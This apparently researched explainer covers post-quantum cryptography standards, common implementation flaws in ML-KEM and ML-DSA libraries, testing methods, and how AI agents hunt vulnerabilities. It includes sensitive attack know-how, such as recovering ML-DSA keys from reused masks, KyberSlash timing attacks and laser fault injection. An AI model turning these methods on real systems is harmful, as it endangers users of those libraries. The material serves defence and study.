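# Can AI language models find vulnerabilities in post-quantum cryptographic software, and what would that mean for cyber defence?

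## What post-quantum cryptography is and where its software can fail

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature schemes that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers expect to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards in August 2024, after an eight-year public competition. ML-KEM (FIPS 203, formerly Kyber) lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-DSA (FIPS 204, formerly Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (FIPS 205, formerly SPHINCS+) produce digital signatures. The mathematics behind these schemes has had years of public scrutiny, but much of the software is new. An attacker who cannot break the mathematics may still find a mistake in the software, and language models can now search code for such mistakes.

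### What the new schemes replace

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, uses public-key cryptography for key agreement and digital signatures. In key agreement, a browser and a server that have never communicated before exchange a few public messages and compute the same secret key, which they use to encrypt the rest of the conversation. An eavesdropper who sees every message cannot compute the key. A digital signature proves where a message came from, because only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone can check it against the matching public key. A website's certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a domain name. Without it, an impostor could pose as the website and complete key agreement with the browser.

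RSA and elliptic curves have done this work for decades. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. An elliptic-curve public key is a point that its owner computed by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times, and it is secure only as long as nobody can recover that number. Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, solves both problems by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For an RSA key of more than 600 digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it.

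Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, rate the security of RSA and elliptic curves against such a machine as zero. AES-128, a cipher that encrypts data once both sides hold a key, would be weakened but not broken, so the upgrade concentrates on key agreement and signatures. No machine of the required size exists. Google's Willow chip of December 2024 has 105 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, while the review estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take just under a million. But such estimates keep falling. Cloudflare (2026), whose network relays traffic for many websites, reported in April that the quantum-computing company Oratomic had estimated that only about 10,000 qubits would be needed to break P-256, a common elliptic curve. Oratomic deliberately withheld crucial details.

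Waiting for a quantum computer to arrive before replacing today's encryption would expose everything sent in the meantime, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Collecting the traffic takes only a position on the network and enough disk space. Mothukuri and Parizi point to an hour in April 2020 when the Russian operator Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of addresses, many of them belonging to large American technology companies, and drew their traffic through its own network. A configuration error could explain the episode, so it is better evidence that mass collection is feasible than that anyone is doing it. Digital signatures do not face the same risk, because an attacker cannot forge one until a quantum computer exists. Cloudflare upgraded encryption first for this reason, according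 to IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas*.

### Noisy equations

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on the fact that linear equations are easy to solve until somebody adds small errors to them. Suppose Alice picks two secret numbers, a = 3 and b = 5, and works only with remainders after division by 17, so that 41 counts as 7. She publishes three equations whose right-hand sides may each be off by one:

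2a + 7b ≈ 8
5a + 4b ≈ 1
8a + 13b ≈ 3

The exact values are 7, 1 and 4. Someone who treats the first two equations as exact and solves them by school algebra gets a = 6 and b = 14, which are far from the secret values and make the third equation come out at 9 instead of 3. With numbers this small, an attacker can try all 289 pairs, and only 3 and 5 fit every equation to within one. ML-KEM-768, the version in common use on the web, has a public key of 768 numbers and takes remainders on division by 3,329. Nobody knows a practical way to solve noisy equations of that size, with or without a quantum computer. Cryptographers call the problem module learning with errors, where "module" refers to a regular structure in the coefficients that keeps the keys short.

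Bob can use Alice's equations to send her a secret bit. He adds the first two together, which gives 7a + 11b ≈ 9. He sends this equation unchanged for a zero. For a one, he first adds 8, roughly half of 17, to the right-hand side, which turns the 9 into 17, which reduces to 0. Alice knows a and b, so she computes the exact left-hand side, 76, which reduces to 8, and subtracts that 8 from the number she received. She gets 1 if Bob sent a zero and 9 if he sent a one. The error is too small for her to confuse a value near 0 with one near half of 17. In the real scheme, Bob also adds errors of his own so that an onlooker cannot work out which equations he combined, and both sides derive their shared key from many such bits.

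ML-DSA starts from a similar public key. To sign a message, the signer draws a fresh random mask y, obtains a challenge c by hashing, and releases z = cs + y, where s is the secret. Bernstein's *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) gives the full calculation, in which each of these letters stands for polynomials with 256 coefficients. With single numbers, a secret of 3, a challenge of 2 and a mask of 40 give z = 46. An observer who sees only the 2 and the 46 cannot tell whether the secret is 3 and the mask 40, or the secret is 5 and the mask 36. The verifier needs neither the secret nor the mask, because the public equations are enough to check that z fits the challenge. The signer must use each mask only once. If the signer used 40 again with a challenge of 5, the result would be 55, and subtracting the first signature from the second would cancel the mask and leave 9, which is the secret multiplied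 by 3, the difference between the two challenges.

SLH-DSA builds signatures from a hash function, which condenses any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. It doesn't rely on noisy equations, so an advance in solving them would not weaken it. However, in the comparison that accompanies Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, a compact SLH-DSA signature takes up 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, and requires about 14,000 times as much computation to produce.

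### Three layers where a flaw can lie

The mathematics described so far is the scheme, and a flaw in it affects every product that uses the scheme, however careful the programmers were. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found such a flaw in SIKE, a key-agreement candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition. They recovered keys for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's users could only abandon it. SIKE relied on a different mathematical problem from ML-KEM.

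The core code carries out the scheme's arithmetic. In both official programs that Dilithium's designers submitted to NIST in 2017, this code mistakenly used the same random number to mask two neighbouring coefficients when signing. Subtracting one masked coefficient from the other cancels the mask, much as in the example of 40 used twice. The scheme itself was sound. Bernstein notes that the faulty programs passed the submission's known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with stored results, and that software with this flaw works normally alongside correct software.

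The code around the core parses, stores and transmits keys, messages and signatures. ML-KEM packs each number of a public key into twelve bits, which can hold values up to 4,095, but the scheme allows nothing above 3,328. The standard therefore requires software to reject a key that contains a larger value. CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptographic library for the Go programming language, skipped this check when it loaded a stored private key in expanded form. *Roughly one in twelve*, a 2026 write-up by an engineer who compared five ML-KEM libraries, traces the gap to two code changes that were each consistent on their own. One added the strict check for public keys, and the other sent the public key embedded in a private key through an older routine that lacked the check.

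### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Counts of flaws, including those that language models find, depend heavily on what people count as a flaw. A bug is any mistake in a program. For instance, one ML-DSA library occasionally produced signatures that did not conform to the standard. Bernstein counts this as only a bug, because nobody has shown that those signatures leak anything about the key.

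A departure from the standard is code that breaks a written rule, whether or not it causes harm. CIRCL's missing check is an example. An attacker who can plant a malformed private key in a victim's storage could also plant a key of their own choosing, so the missing check gives them nothing new. But CIRCL silently corrects faulty keys from other software, which hides bugs in that software. The maintainers closed the report without a fix and advised users to store the short seed from which software can regenerate a key. People can also disagree about the rule itself. The same engineer found that BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, loaded private keys without recomputing a stored hash. A maintainer replied that the function existed only for testing, but added the check anyway.

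A vulnerability lets an attacker do something the software was meant to prevent, and an exploit is a working method for doing it. A vulnerability can be known for years before anyone publishes an exploit. Dilithium's designers announced in 2018 that the repeated masks "can easily be exploited to recover the secret key", but Bernstein found no public demonstration. In 2026 he put the equivalent mistake into ML-DSA software and wrote an exploit for it. From a public key and two signatures, his program computed a working substitute for the secret key in one second on one laptop core and forged signatures on messages of his choice.

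A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its number identifies a flaw but is a poor guide to how serious the flaw is. Bernstein lists eight CVEs that mention Dilithium or ML-DSA and counts none as severe, by which he means that an attacker could use the flaw to quickly forge signatures on new messages. He also draws on an older analysis by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner of 312 CVEs in eight cryptographic libraries between 2010 and 2020. Only 27.2% of those entries concerned the cryptography itself. About a third of the 312 were rated severe, but only 11 of these were cryptographic, and some of the others were memory-handling errors. In three of the libraries, vulnerabilities stayed exploitable for about five years on average. The study predates post-quantum code, so its proportions may not carry over, but it gives good reason to look beyond the arithmetic when searching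 a cryptographic library.

### The libraries and who depends on them

Most programmers call a library rather than write cryptography themselves, and a handful of libraries serve most of the products that people use. *Roughly one in twelve* traces most of the dependencies below. Bernstein adds Firefox and OpenSSH, and CoderLegion's *Post-Quantum TLS Migration* covers OpenSSL.

| Library | Who depends on it |
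|---|---|
| BoringSSL (Google) | Chrome, Android, Cloudflare's servers |
| OpenSSL | Web servers such as nginx; version 3.5 and later offer ML-KEM by default |
| AWS-LC (Amazon) | Amazon's key management service; rustls, a TLS library for programs in Rust |
| mlkem-native (Linux Foundation) | AWS-LC, and libOQS, a collection of post-quantum schemes |
| Go standard library | Servers written in Go, including Kubernetes, which manages large groups of machines |
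| libcrux (Cryspen) | The messaging app Signal, Firefox, OpenSSH |
| wolfSSL | Embedded and other small devices |

The rows overlap because some of the libraries share code. AWS-LC began as an offshoot of BoringSSL, but in March 2026 it replaced its inherited ML-KEM code with mlkem-native. A flaw in BoringSSL's ML-KEM arithmetic would therefore no longer affect Amazon's key service, but a flaw in mlkem-native could affect both that service and many Rust servers.

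### How much of the web has switched

In December 2026, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement, up from just over 65% in April, according to the company's own figures, reported in GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Automated traffic uses it less. With bots included, the share of requests was 57.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare data compiled in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*.

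These percentages describe Cloudflare's traffic, not the whole web, and cover only the visitor's side of the connection. Cloudflare often fetches the page over a second connection from the website owner's machine, called the origin server. Only 18% of origin servers support post-quantum key agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. In an independent study, *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) probed a million domains from 11 places around the world. By March 2026, nearly half of the 684,494 domains they could follow throughout used post-quantum key agreement by default. Two providers, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70% of the deployment.

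Almost all of those domains used X25519MLKEM768, a "hybrid" scheme that combines ML-KEM with X25519, an older elliptic-curve method. An attacker who learns the ML-KEM secret through a software flaw must still break X25519 to read the traffic. The hybrid scheme does not protect against a memory error that lets the attacker take over the server.

Signatures are much further behind. The connections in Cloudflare's 73% still rely on classical certificates to prove the website's identity, and the company doesn't expect to be ready to issue post-quantum ones until 2027. Part of the reason is that post-quantum signatures are larger. An Ed25519 signature, a common elliptic-curve type, takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and a single connection usually carries several signatures. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (Cao, 2026)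 reports that post-quantum certificates make the opening exchange between five and more than twenty times larger.

The change also involves more parties. A browser and a server can adopt a new key agreement between themselves, but new certificates require changes from certificate authorities, the tools that issue and renew certificates, and every public web server. Feisty Duck's *The state of post quantum cryptography* calls downgrade attacks the messiest part. As long as browsers accept the old kind of certificate for a site, an attacker who can forge one can use it even if the site has adopted the new kind.

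Cloudflare's public resolver, which translates domain names into network addresses, already checks ML-DSA-44 signatures on domain name records, according to *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*. Firefox and OpenSSH had not yet rolled out ML-DSA when Bernstein looked in 2026, though both already used libcrux. That left time to find flaws in libcrux's signature code before their users came to depend on it.

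## Where post-quantum code breaks

Post-quantum software uses private keys for ML-KEM decapsulation, which recovers a shared key from a received message, and for ML-DSA signing. Both operations consist of short routines that unpack, multiply, round and compare numbers, and each routine is prone to different mistakes. Some mistakes make every connection fail, so programmers find them quickly. Others leave the output correct for all inputs, or at least for every input that an honest user would send.

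### ML-KEM decapsulation

In the earlier example, Bob used Alice's noisy equations to send her a secret bit. His part corresponds to encapsulation and hers to decapsulation. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full procedure for Kyber, which ML-KEM follows with small changes. Alice's program unpacks the ciphertext, uses the private key to recover 256 secret bits, encrypts those bits again exactly as Bob should have done, and compares the result with the ciphertext she received.

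An ML-KEM-768 ciphertext contains 768 ten-bit numbers and 256 four-bit numbers, 1,088 bytes in all. The numbers in a public key take twelve bits each, so every two are packed into three bytes, with the middle byte split evenly between them. In the code that does this packing, a missing range check is much easier to overlook than a wrong bit shift, which scrambles every key.

Only 3,329 of the 4,096 possible twelve-bit values are valid, so a program must reject the other 767. Suppose a key contains the number 5, encoded as 000000000101. The pattern 110100000110 encodes 3,334, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 3,329. A program that reduces 3,334 to 5 instead of rejecting it will treat the two patterns as the same. Every number from 0 to 766 has a second encoding like this, so many different byte strings can represent the same key. ML-KEM mixes a hash of the public key into the shared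 key. If Bob's library hashes the bytes as they arrived and Alice's library reduces the numbers and re-encodes them before hashing, they will get different shared keys.

Honest key generation never produces an invalid number, so tests with honest keys never trigger a rejection. Random bytes are also a poor test, because a faulty library can reject them almost as reliably as a correct one. The chance that 768 random twelve-bit numbers are all valid is less than one in 10⁶⁹, so a correct library will practically always reject them. A library that checked only the first hundred numbers would wrongly accept a random string only about once in a billion tries. A better test sets a single number to 3,329, the smallest invalid value, leaves the rest valid, and repeats this for each position.

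After unpacking, Alice's program multiplies polynomials with 256 coefficients. The school method takes 65,536 multiplications for each pair, so libraries use the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the fast Fourier transform that needs far fewer. Its basic step combines two coefficients a and b with a fixed constant ω to produce a + ωb and a − ωb, each reduced to its remainder after division by 3,329. Reduction takes time, so programmers often let the numbers grow through several steps first. A signed 16-bit integer can hold nine times 3,329 but not ten times, and a sum that passes the limit wraps round to a negative number. This may happen only for an unusual combination of inputs. Overflows also caused the ML-DSA library to occasionally produce non-conformant signatures, and Bernstein notes that its tests had not covered enough inputs to catch them before release.

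Reduction can also leak secrets through its running time. *Hard-to-Find Bugs in a Post-Quantum Age* (Steinbach, Rønne and Großschädl) gives the example of a line that subtracts the modulus only if a number is too large, which makes the running time depend on a number that may be secret. The safe version always subtracts the modulus, then uses bit operations to add back either the modulus or zero.

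Decryption then rounds each coefficient to a bit. A coefficient between 833 and 2,496 is closer to half of 3,329 than to zero, so it decodes to a one. Any other coefficient decodes to a zero. Bob's errors are so small that an honest ciphertext for Kyber768 decodes wrongly with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁶⁵. If a programmer put the boundary at 834 instead of 833, tests with honest messages would almost certainly never reveal the mistake, however many were run.

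If Alice stopped at this point, a dishonest Bob could work out her private key. Her secrets were a = 3 and b = 5, with remainders after division by 17. Suppose Bob sends the equation a ≈ 6. Alice subtracts 3 from 6 and gets 3, which is closer to 0 than to 8, so she decodes a zero. If he sends a ≈ 8, she gets 5 and decodes a one. Bob can tell which bit she decoded from the key she then uses. If a had been 1, she would already have decoded a one when he sent 6, so Bob can work out a from the number at which the bit changes.

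ML-KEM prevents this by requiring Bob to derive all the randomness in his encryption from a hash of the secret bits and the public key. Alice hashes the bits she decoded in the same way, repeats the encryption and compares the result with the ciphertext Bob sent. If they differ anywhere, she outputs a substitute key, which she derives from Bob's ciphertext and a secret string z that she keeps with her private key. Bob cannot tell the substitute from a real key.

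Honest traffic never triggers the substitute key, so mistakes in this last step don't affect normal use. Code that compares only half of the ciphertext works with every other library. Code that accidentally leaves z filled with zeros does too, but an attacker could then compute and recognise the substitute key. A comparison that stops at the first difference leaks information through its running time. Bernstein and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on FrodoKEM, another key-agreement scheme built on noisy equations.

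### ML-DSA signing

An ML-DSA signer first generates a mask, the y in z = cs + y. In Bernstein's description of ML-DSA-44, the program hashes a stored secret K together with 32 fresh random bytes and the message. It expands the result into a stream of bytes and cuts that into 1,024 integers of 18 bits each, which give the coefficients of y. Every four integers occupy nine bytes, and fast code has a separate line of shifts for each integer. Programmers tend to copy and paste these lines, and one wrong index can make neighbouring coefficients equal, as happened in Dilithium's 2017 software. In OpenSSL's version of the routine, typing "&" instead of a minus sign in one constant would make every second coefficient predictable.

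Programmers can also get the hash input wrong. It consists of K (32 bytes), fresh randomness (32 bytes) and a digest of the message (64 bytes). A programmer who passes a length of 32 instead of 128 hashes only K, so every message gets the same mask. ML-DSA also has an optional variant without fresh randomness. If the programmer forgets to copy K into the private key in this variant, K stays at zero and anyone can compute the mask from public data.

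The program then multiplies the mask by part of the public key, using a fast transform like ML-KEM's, and splits each coefficient of the result into a high part and a low part. It hashes the high parts together with the message to obtain the challenge c. In ML-DSA-44, splitting a coefficient means dividing by 190,464 and rounding. Values just below the modulus, 8,380,417, need a special rule that wraps the high part round to zero. The public key leaves out some low-order digits to save space, so each signature carries "hints" that the verifier uses to correct its rounding. Edge cases are easy to get wrong here. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of flaws in Rust packages, describes such a mistake in libcrux's hint code.

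After computing z = cs + y, the signer must discard z if it would reveal something about the secret. Suppose the mask y ranges from 0 to 100, the secret s ranges from 0 to 5, and the challenge c is 2, so cs lies between 0 and 10. If the signer released z = 106, an observer would know that cs is at least 6 and s is at least 3. Any z from 10 to 100 fits every possible secret equally well, so the signer releases only results in that range and otherwise starts again with a new mask.

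Verifiers check the size of z too, so a programmer who forgets this test will soon see rejected signatures. But the signer must also test the low parts of an intermediate result, and verifiers do not repeat that test. Without it, the signer would release some signatures that it should have discarded, which verify but leak information about the private key. The loop also needs a counter that changes the mask on each attempt. If the program never advances it, the loop draws the same mask, fails the same test and never finishes.

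A correct signer takes longer when it needs more attempts, so an observer can count the attempts by timing it. This is harmless because the number of attempts does not depend on the private key. The running time of constant-time code may vary, as long as the variation does not depend on secrets.

### Why wrong code passes its tests

A signature library's tests usually generate a key, sign a message and verify the signature, and programmers often check that other libraries accept the signature too. Neither test checks the mask, because a verifier will accept a signature made with any mask of the right size. Known-answer tests missed the repeated masks in Dilithium because the optimised program had started as a copy of the reference program and contained the same mistake.

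Known-answer tests can catch a bad mask if the stored answers come from correct code and the test controls the randomness. ML-DSA randomises its signatures by default, and Bernstein found that many libraries have no known-answer tests for randomised functions. SUPERCOP, a benchmarking collection he runs with Tanja Lange, makes these tests possible by substituting a predictable random number generator. It includes stored answers for 1,308 of its 1,470 algorithms.

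Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia (2026), in *Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing*, tested code without stored answers. They took a valid input, flipped one bit and checked whether the output changed as it should. One test encapsulates a key, flips a bit of the ciphertext and decapsulates it. If the same key comes out, the test program deliberately crashes, and AFL++, a fuzzer that runs a program on many altered inputs, records the crash. In other tests, they altered public keys, private keys, messages and signatures, or the bytes on either side of an input, where a change should make no difference. They also tried a random number generator that always returned the same byte.

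They ran the tests on three versions of LibOQS (a snapshot from November 2018, version 0.4.0 and version 0.8.0), which together contain most of the reference programs from NIST's competition. Testing each version took between nine and about fourteen and a half hours on 31 processor cores. The tests found 265 cases in which the output did not change when an input did. They also found 38 hangs, 50 segmentation faults (crashes caused by a program accessing memory that does not belong to it) and five buffer overflows.

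These totals overstate the number of separate mistakes, because Fenzi and colleagues counted every parameter set and every version of LibOQS separately. One faulty line shared by two parameter sets in two versions counts four times. Many of the 265 cases may not be mistakes. For instance, altering z in a private key doesn't change the result for an honest ciphertext, because the program uses z only when it rejects a ciphertext. But some findings were real and serious. For certain parameter sets of NTRU, a competitor of Kyber, the reference program failed to protect against altered ciphertexts, which is the purpose of the re-encryption check. Its developers fixed this in 2020.

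All three versions predate the final standards, so the totals don't show how good today's ML-KEM and ML-DSA libraries are. They are better evidence of how well the method works. When Fenzi and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same collection, it appeared less effective at finding both crashes and logical errors.

Testers can also find bugs without stored answers by comparing several implementations, which is called differential testing. *Finding bugs in implementations of HQC the fifth post quantum standard* reports that the security company Quarkslab used it on LibOQS and got inconsistent decapsulation results for HQC, another key-agreement scheme. The cause was two bugs in HQC's own reference program, which other programmers would naturally use as a starting point.

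Some bugs require such a rare combination of inputs that no reasonable number of random tests would trigger them. At a billion runs a second, a bug that affects one run in 2⁶⁴ would take almost 600 years to appear, on average. Steinbach and colleagues define a hard-to-find bug as one that appears only under rare conditions, can break a cryptographic guarantee, and is likely to escape standard tests and light fuzzing. The rare condition can be an input, a compiler setting or a type of processor.

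They documented about 15 cases from open-source post-quantum libraries and wrote test inputs for five schemes. They started with NIST's official test cases, added inputs that reproduce the known bugs, and made malformed inputs by flipping bits in signatures, adding padding or shifting data by a byte. Their tests also measure running times and compare results between Intel-type and ARM processors.

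Most of the flaws Steinbach and colleagues collected are timing leaks in polynomial arithmetic or rounding differences in Falcon, a signature scheme that NIST is standardising as FN-DSA. Falcon uses floating-point numbers, which different processors can round slightly differently, so the same key and message can produce different signatures. Steinbach and colleagues cite an experiment that used about 300,000 such signatures to recover the private key and succeeded in 70 to 76% of attempts.

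The study is a useful list of what can go wrong, but it can't show how common each kind of bug is, because it draws on bugs that people had already found. Its definition of "hard to find" is also broad. It includes KyberSlash, a timing leak in Kyber software, because the leak depends on compiler settings, even though an affected program leaks whenever it decapsulates.

### Leaks that correct output hides

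KyberSlash arises in the rounding step of decapsulation, where the reference code divided by 3,329. The number it divided depended on the coefficient being rounded. It was 1,664 for a coefficient of 0 and 4,994 for a coefficient of 1,665. A processor's division instruction can take longer for some numbers than for others, so the code's running time can depend on the secret bits.

Kyber's programmers wrote an ordinary division in C. They had reason to think that the compiled code would never use a division instruction, because compilers normally replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. But GCC, one of the most common compilers, generally keeps the division when a programmer asks for small code, as programmers of embedded devices often do. Bernstein and colleagues found that a 2024 version of GCC kept it even when optimising for speed on 32-bit MIPS processors.

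They called this leak KyberSlash1. KyberSlash2 is a similar division in the routine that compresses the re-encrypted ciphertext. The division is harmless on Bob's side because his ciphertext is public, but on Alice's side its timing can reveal whether a crafted ciphertext decoded to the bits the attacker expected, which the re-encryption check was supposed to hide. An attacker sends many such ciphertexts, times the decapsulations and works out the private key piece by piece.

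| Leak | Processor | Scheme | Decapsulations | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | Kyber512 | 1,835,008 | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4 | Kyber768 | 24,576 | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-A55 | Kyber768 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

The attack on the Raspberry Pi took two to four hours, and the attacker's program had to run on the same processor as the victim's. The attack on the Cortex-M4, a small microcontroller, took less than four minutes, mostly spent sending 6,144 ciphertexts to the device. It also worked when a separate device measured the time from outside, so an attacker does not always need to run code on the target. On the Cortex-A55, a more powerful processor, the attack needed 1,500 times as many decapsulations. Maintainers quickly patched the affected libraries.

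The same mistake turned up in ML-DSA code eleven months after the KyberSlash paper. RustSec's *Timing side-channel in ML-DSA decomposition* (2025) describes a division in RustCrypto, a family of cryptographic packages for Rust. It was in the routine that splits coefficients into high and low parts, and some of the numbers being divided came from the private key. An automatic tool found it by searching the compiled program for division instructions.

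The fix was to multiply by a stored constant and drop the last 48 bits of the result. In the same way, a program can divide a small number by 3 by multiplying it by 86 and dropping the last eight bits, which divides by 256 and rounds down. For 11, the multiplication gives 946, and dropping the bits leaves 3. The flaw, CVE-2026-22705, has a RustSec severity score of 6.4 out of 10. According to GitHub's *RustCrypto* (2026), the person who reported it had not written an exploit, so it's unclear how many measurements an attack would take.

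Code that avoids division can still leak secrets. PQShield, which sells post-quantum software, found a leak in Kyber's reference program that was not visible in the source code. At the start of re-encryption, the program turns each decoded bit into a coefficient, 1,665 for a one and 0 for a zero. An "if" statement would do this, but its running time could reveal the bit. The reference program instead used the bit to build a pattern of all ones or all zeros and combined that pattern with 1,665. This was meant to make the processor carry out the same instructions in both cases.

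Clang, another common compiler, undid this precaution. Its optimiser determined that the result could only be 1,665 or 0 and produced a conditional jump, as if the programmer had written an "if" statement. PQShield found this in versions 15 to 18 of Clang for x86 processors, under several ordinary optimisation settings. The jump is a tiny part of a decapsulation that lasts more than 100,000 processor cycles, but PQShield's demonstration still recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in less than ten minutes on a laptop.

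Kyber's developers moved the operation to a separate file, where Clang could no longer detect that only two results were possible. This stops one known optimisation, but a future compiler could introduce another, and a library that copied and modified the old code could still be vulnerable.

An attacker with physical access to a device can also learn secrets from its power use and electromagnetic emissions. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) tested ML-KEM's final comparison for such leaks on a reprogrammable chip and concluded that the comparison needs stronger protection.

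The attacker can also make the device miscalculate. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both expand a short random seed into many small secret numbers, and the program finds the seed through a pointer, which holds its address in memory. Valsaraj, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *When Randomness Isn't Random*, fired a laser at a microcontroller to corrupt this pointer, so that the program expanded other bytes instead of the seed. If the attacker can predict those bytes, the errors in the noisy equations are no longer secret, and school algebra can solve them. The team recovered keys and messages from ML-KEM and forged ML-DSA signatures, with success rates of up to 100%. They found the same style of code in LibOQS, wolfSSL and two other public collections.

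In wolfSSL, this vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2026-3503. According to the catalogue entry, wolfSSL's *Fault injection attack with ML-DSA and ML-KEM on ARM* (2026), it has a severity of 4.3 out of 10, and only attackers with physical access to an ARM Cortex-M microcontroller can exploit it. It affects versions from 5.8.2 onwards, and wolfSSL added protection in version 5.9.0. The attack poses little risk to a web server in a locked data centre, but matters more for devices that people carry around or leave unattended.

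### How the code compares with RSA and elliptic curves

Some of the arithmetic is easier in post-quantum code. A 2,048-bit RSA number fills 32 machine words of 64 bits each, and an addition may have to carry a one from each word to the next. A carry mistake may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs. One such bug was in OpenSSL for ten years, according to *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*. ML-KEM's coefficients fit into 16 bits and ML-DSA's into 32, so additions don't carry between words. Steinbach and colleagues found that carry errors make up more than 30% of hard-to-find bugs in older public-key software but are almost absent from post-quantum code.

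Other parts of post-quantum code are harder to get right than elliptic-curve code. X25519 has no decoding step or re-encryption check, and its design protects programmers who forget to check whether a received point is valid. An elliptic-curve signature needs one secret random number, but ML-DSA-44 needs 1,024 mask coefficients, and ordinary tests do not detect errors in the code that produces them. ML-DSA also takes a lot of code. Bernstein counted 2,331 lines in OpenSSL's portable version, plus a 1,360-line script that generates faster code for some processors.

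Many of the mistakes also appear in older cryptographic code. Sony's PlayStation 3 reused the secret random number in its elliptic-curve signatures. Java's elliptic-curve code was found in 2022 to accept signatures that consisted of zeros. The cryptographer Paul Kocher warned in 1996 that division instructions and compiler optimisations could cause timing leaks. Compilers still undo precautions against such leaks in elliptic-curve code. In 2026, wolfSSL fixed CVE-2026-3580, in which GCC had turned constant-time code into conditional jumps on RISC-V processors.

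Older software has had decades of use and review, and ML-DSA is slow to catch up because the scheme kept changing. Bernstein counts six incompatible versions of Dilithium between 2017 and 2024, and stored answers for one version do not work for the next. He estimated that a new ML-DSA library will start with about two vulnerabilities on average, based on the rate at which older libraries had accumulated CVEs (between 0.45 and 1.19 per thousand lines of new code). This is a rough guess, because the rates come from other schemes and an earlier decade. It also leaves out the effect of AI, although Bernstein hopes that AI review is removing bugs faster than AI-written code adds them.

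## How language models search for vulnerabilities, and how well they do it

Bernstein's hope for AI review depends on how well language models search for vulnerabilities. The best-documented search is one that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model needed only a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program. It made almost all of its finds without further human help.

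### The search loop

Each search runs in a container that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. The researchers then start a separate agent on each file, because hundreds of agents searching the whole program might report the same bug. They begin with the files rated highest.

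An agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong with it and runs the program to test the guess. It can add lines that print intermediate values or use a debugger to pause the program while it runs. If the guess fails, it tries another. In the end it either reports that it found no bug or writes a report with an input that triggers the bug and instructions for reproducing it. A new agent then reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

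The ratings probably suit ordinary software better than cryptography. A parser that reads public keys would rightly be rated 5, but constants matter more in cryptographic code than elsewhere, because a typo in one can make an ML-DSA mask predictable.

A bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows what an agent can work out from source code. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps and deletes any gap that a new report fills. If the report starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, it adds a new gap to the end of the list. When the list has only one gap, no legitimate report can both delete that gap and add a new one, because the report would have to start before the gap and also after the highest acknowledged byte.

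But TCP's numbers wrap round after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round. On a clock with sixteen hours, 11 is seven hours after 4 and also seven hours before 2, even though 2 comes before 4. OpenBSD never checked that a report started anywhere near the bytes in transit, so an attacker could pick a number roughly halfway round that passed both tests. The bug, which had been there for 27 years, then made OpenBSD delete its only gap, try to attach the new one to nothing, and crash.

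### Why correctness checks decide what models can find

The OpenBSD bug was easy to confirm because the machine crashed. Many memory errors don't cause a visible crash, but programmers can make them do so with AddressSanitizer, a tool built into a test version of a program. It marks the memory around each block of data as out of bounds and stops the program as soon as it reads or writes there. An agent can keep searching without taking up anyone's time until it triggers one of these crashes, which shows that it has found a real bug.

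With such a check, false reports almost disappear. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email. Each came with a crash log and steps to reproduce the bug, and pancake spotted no false positives.

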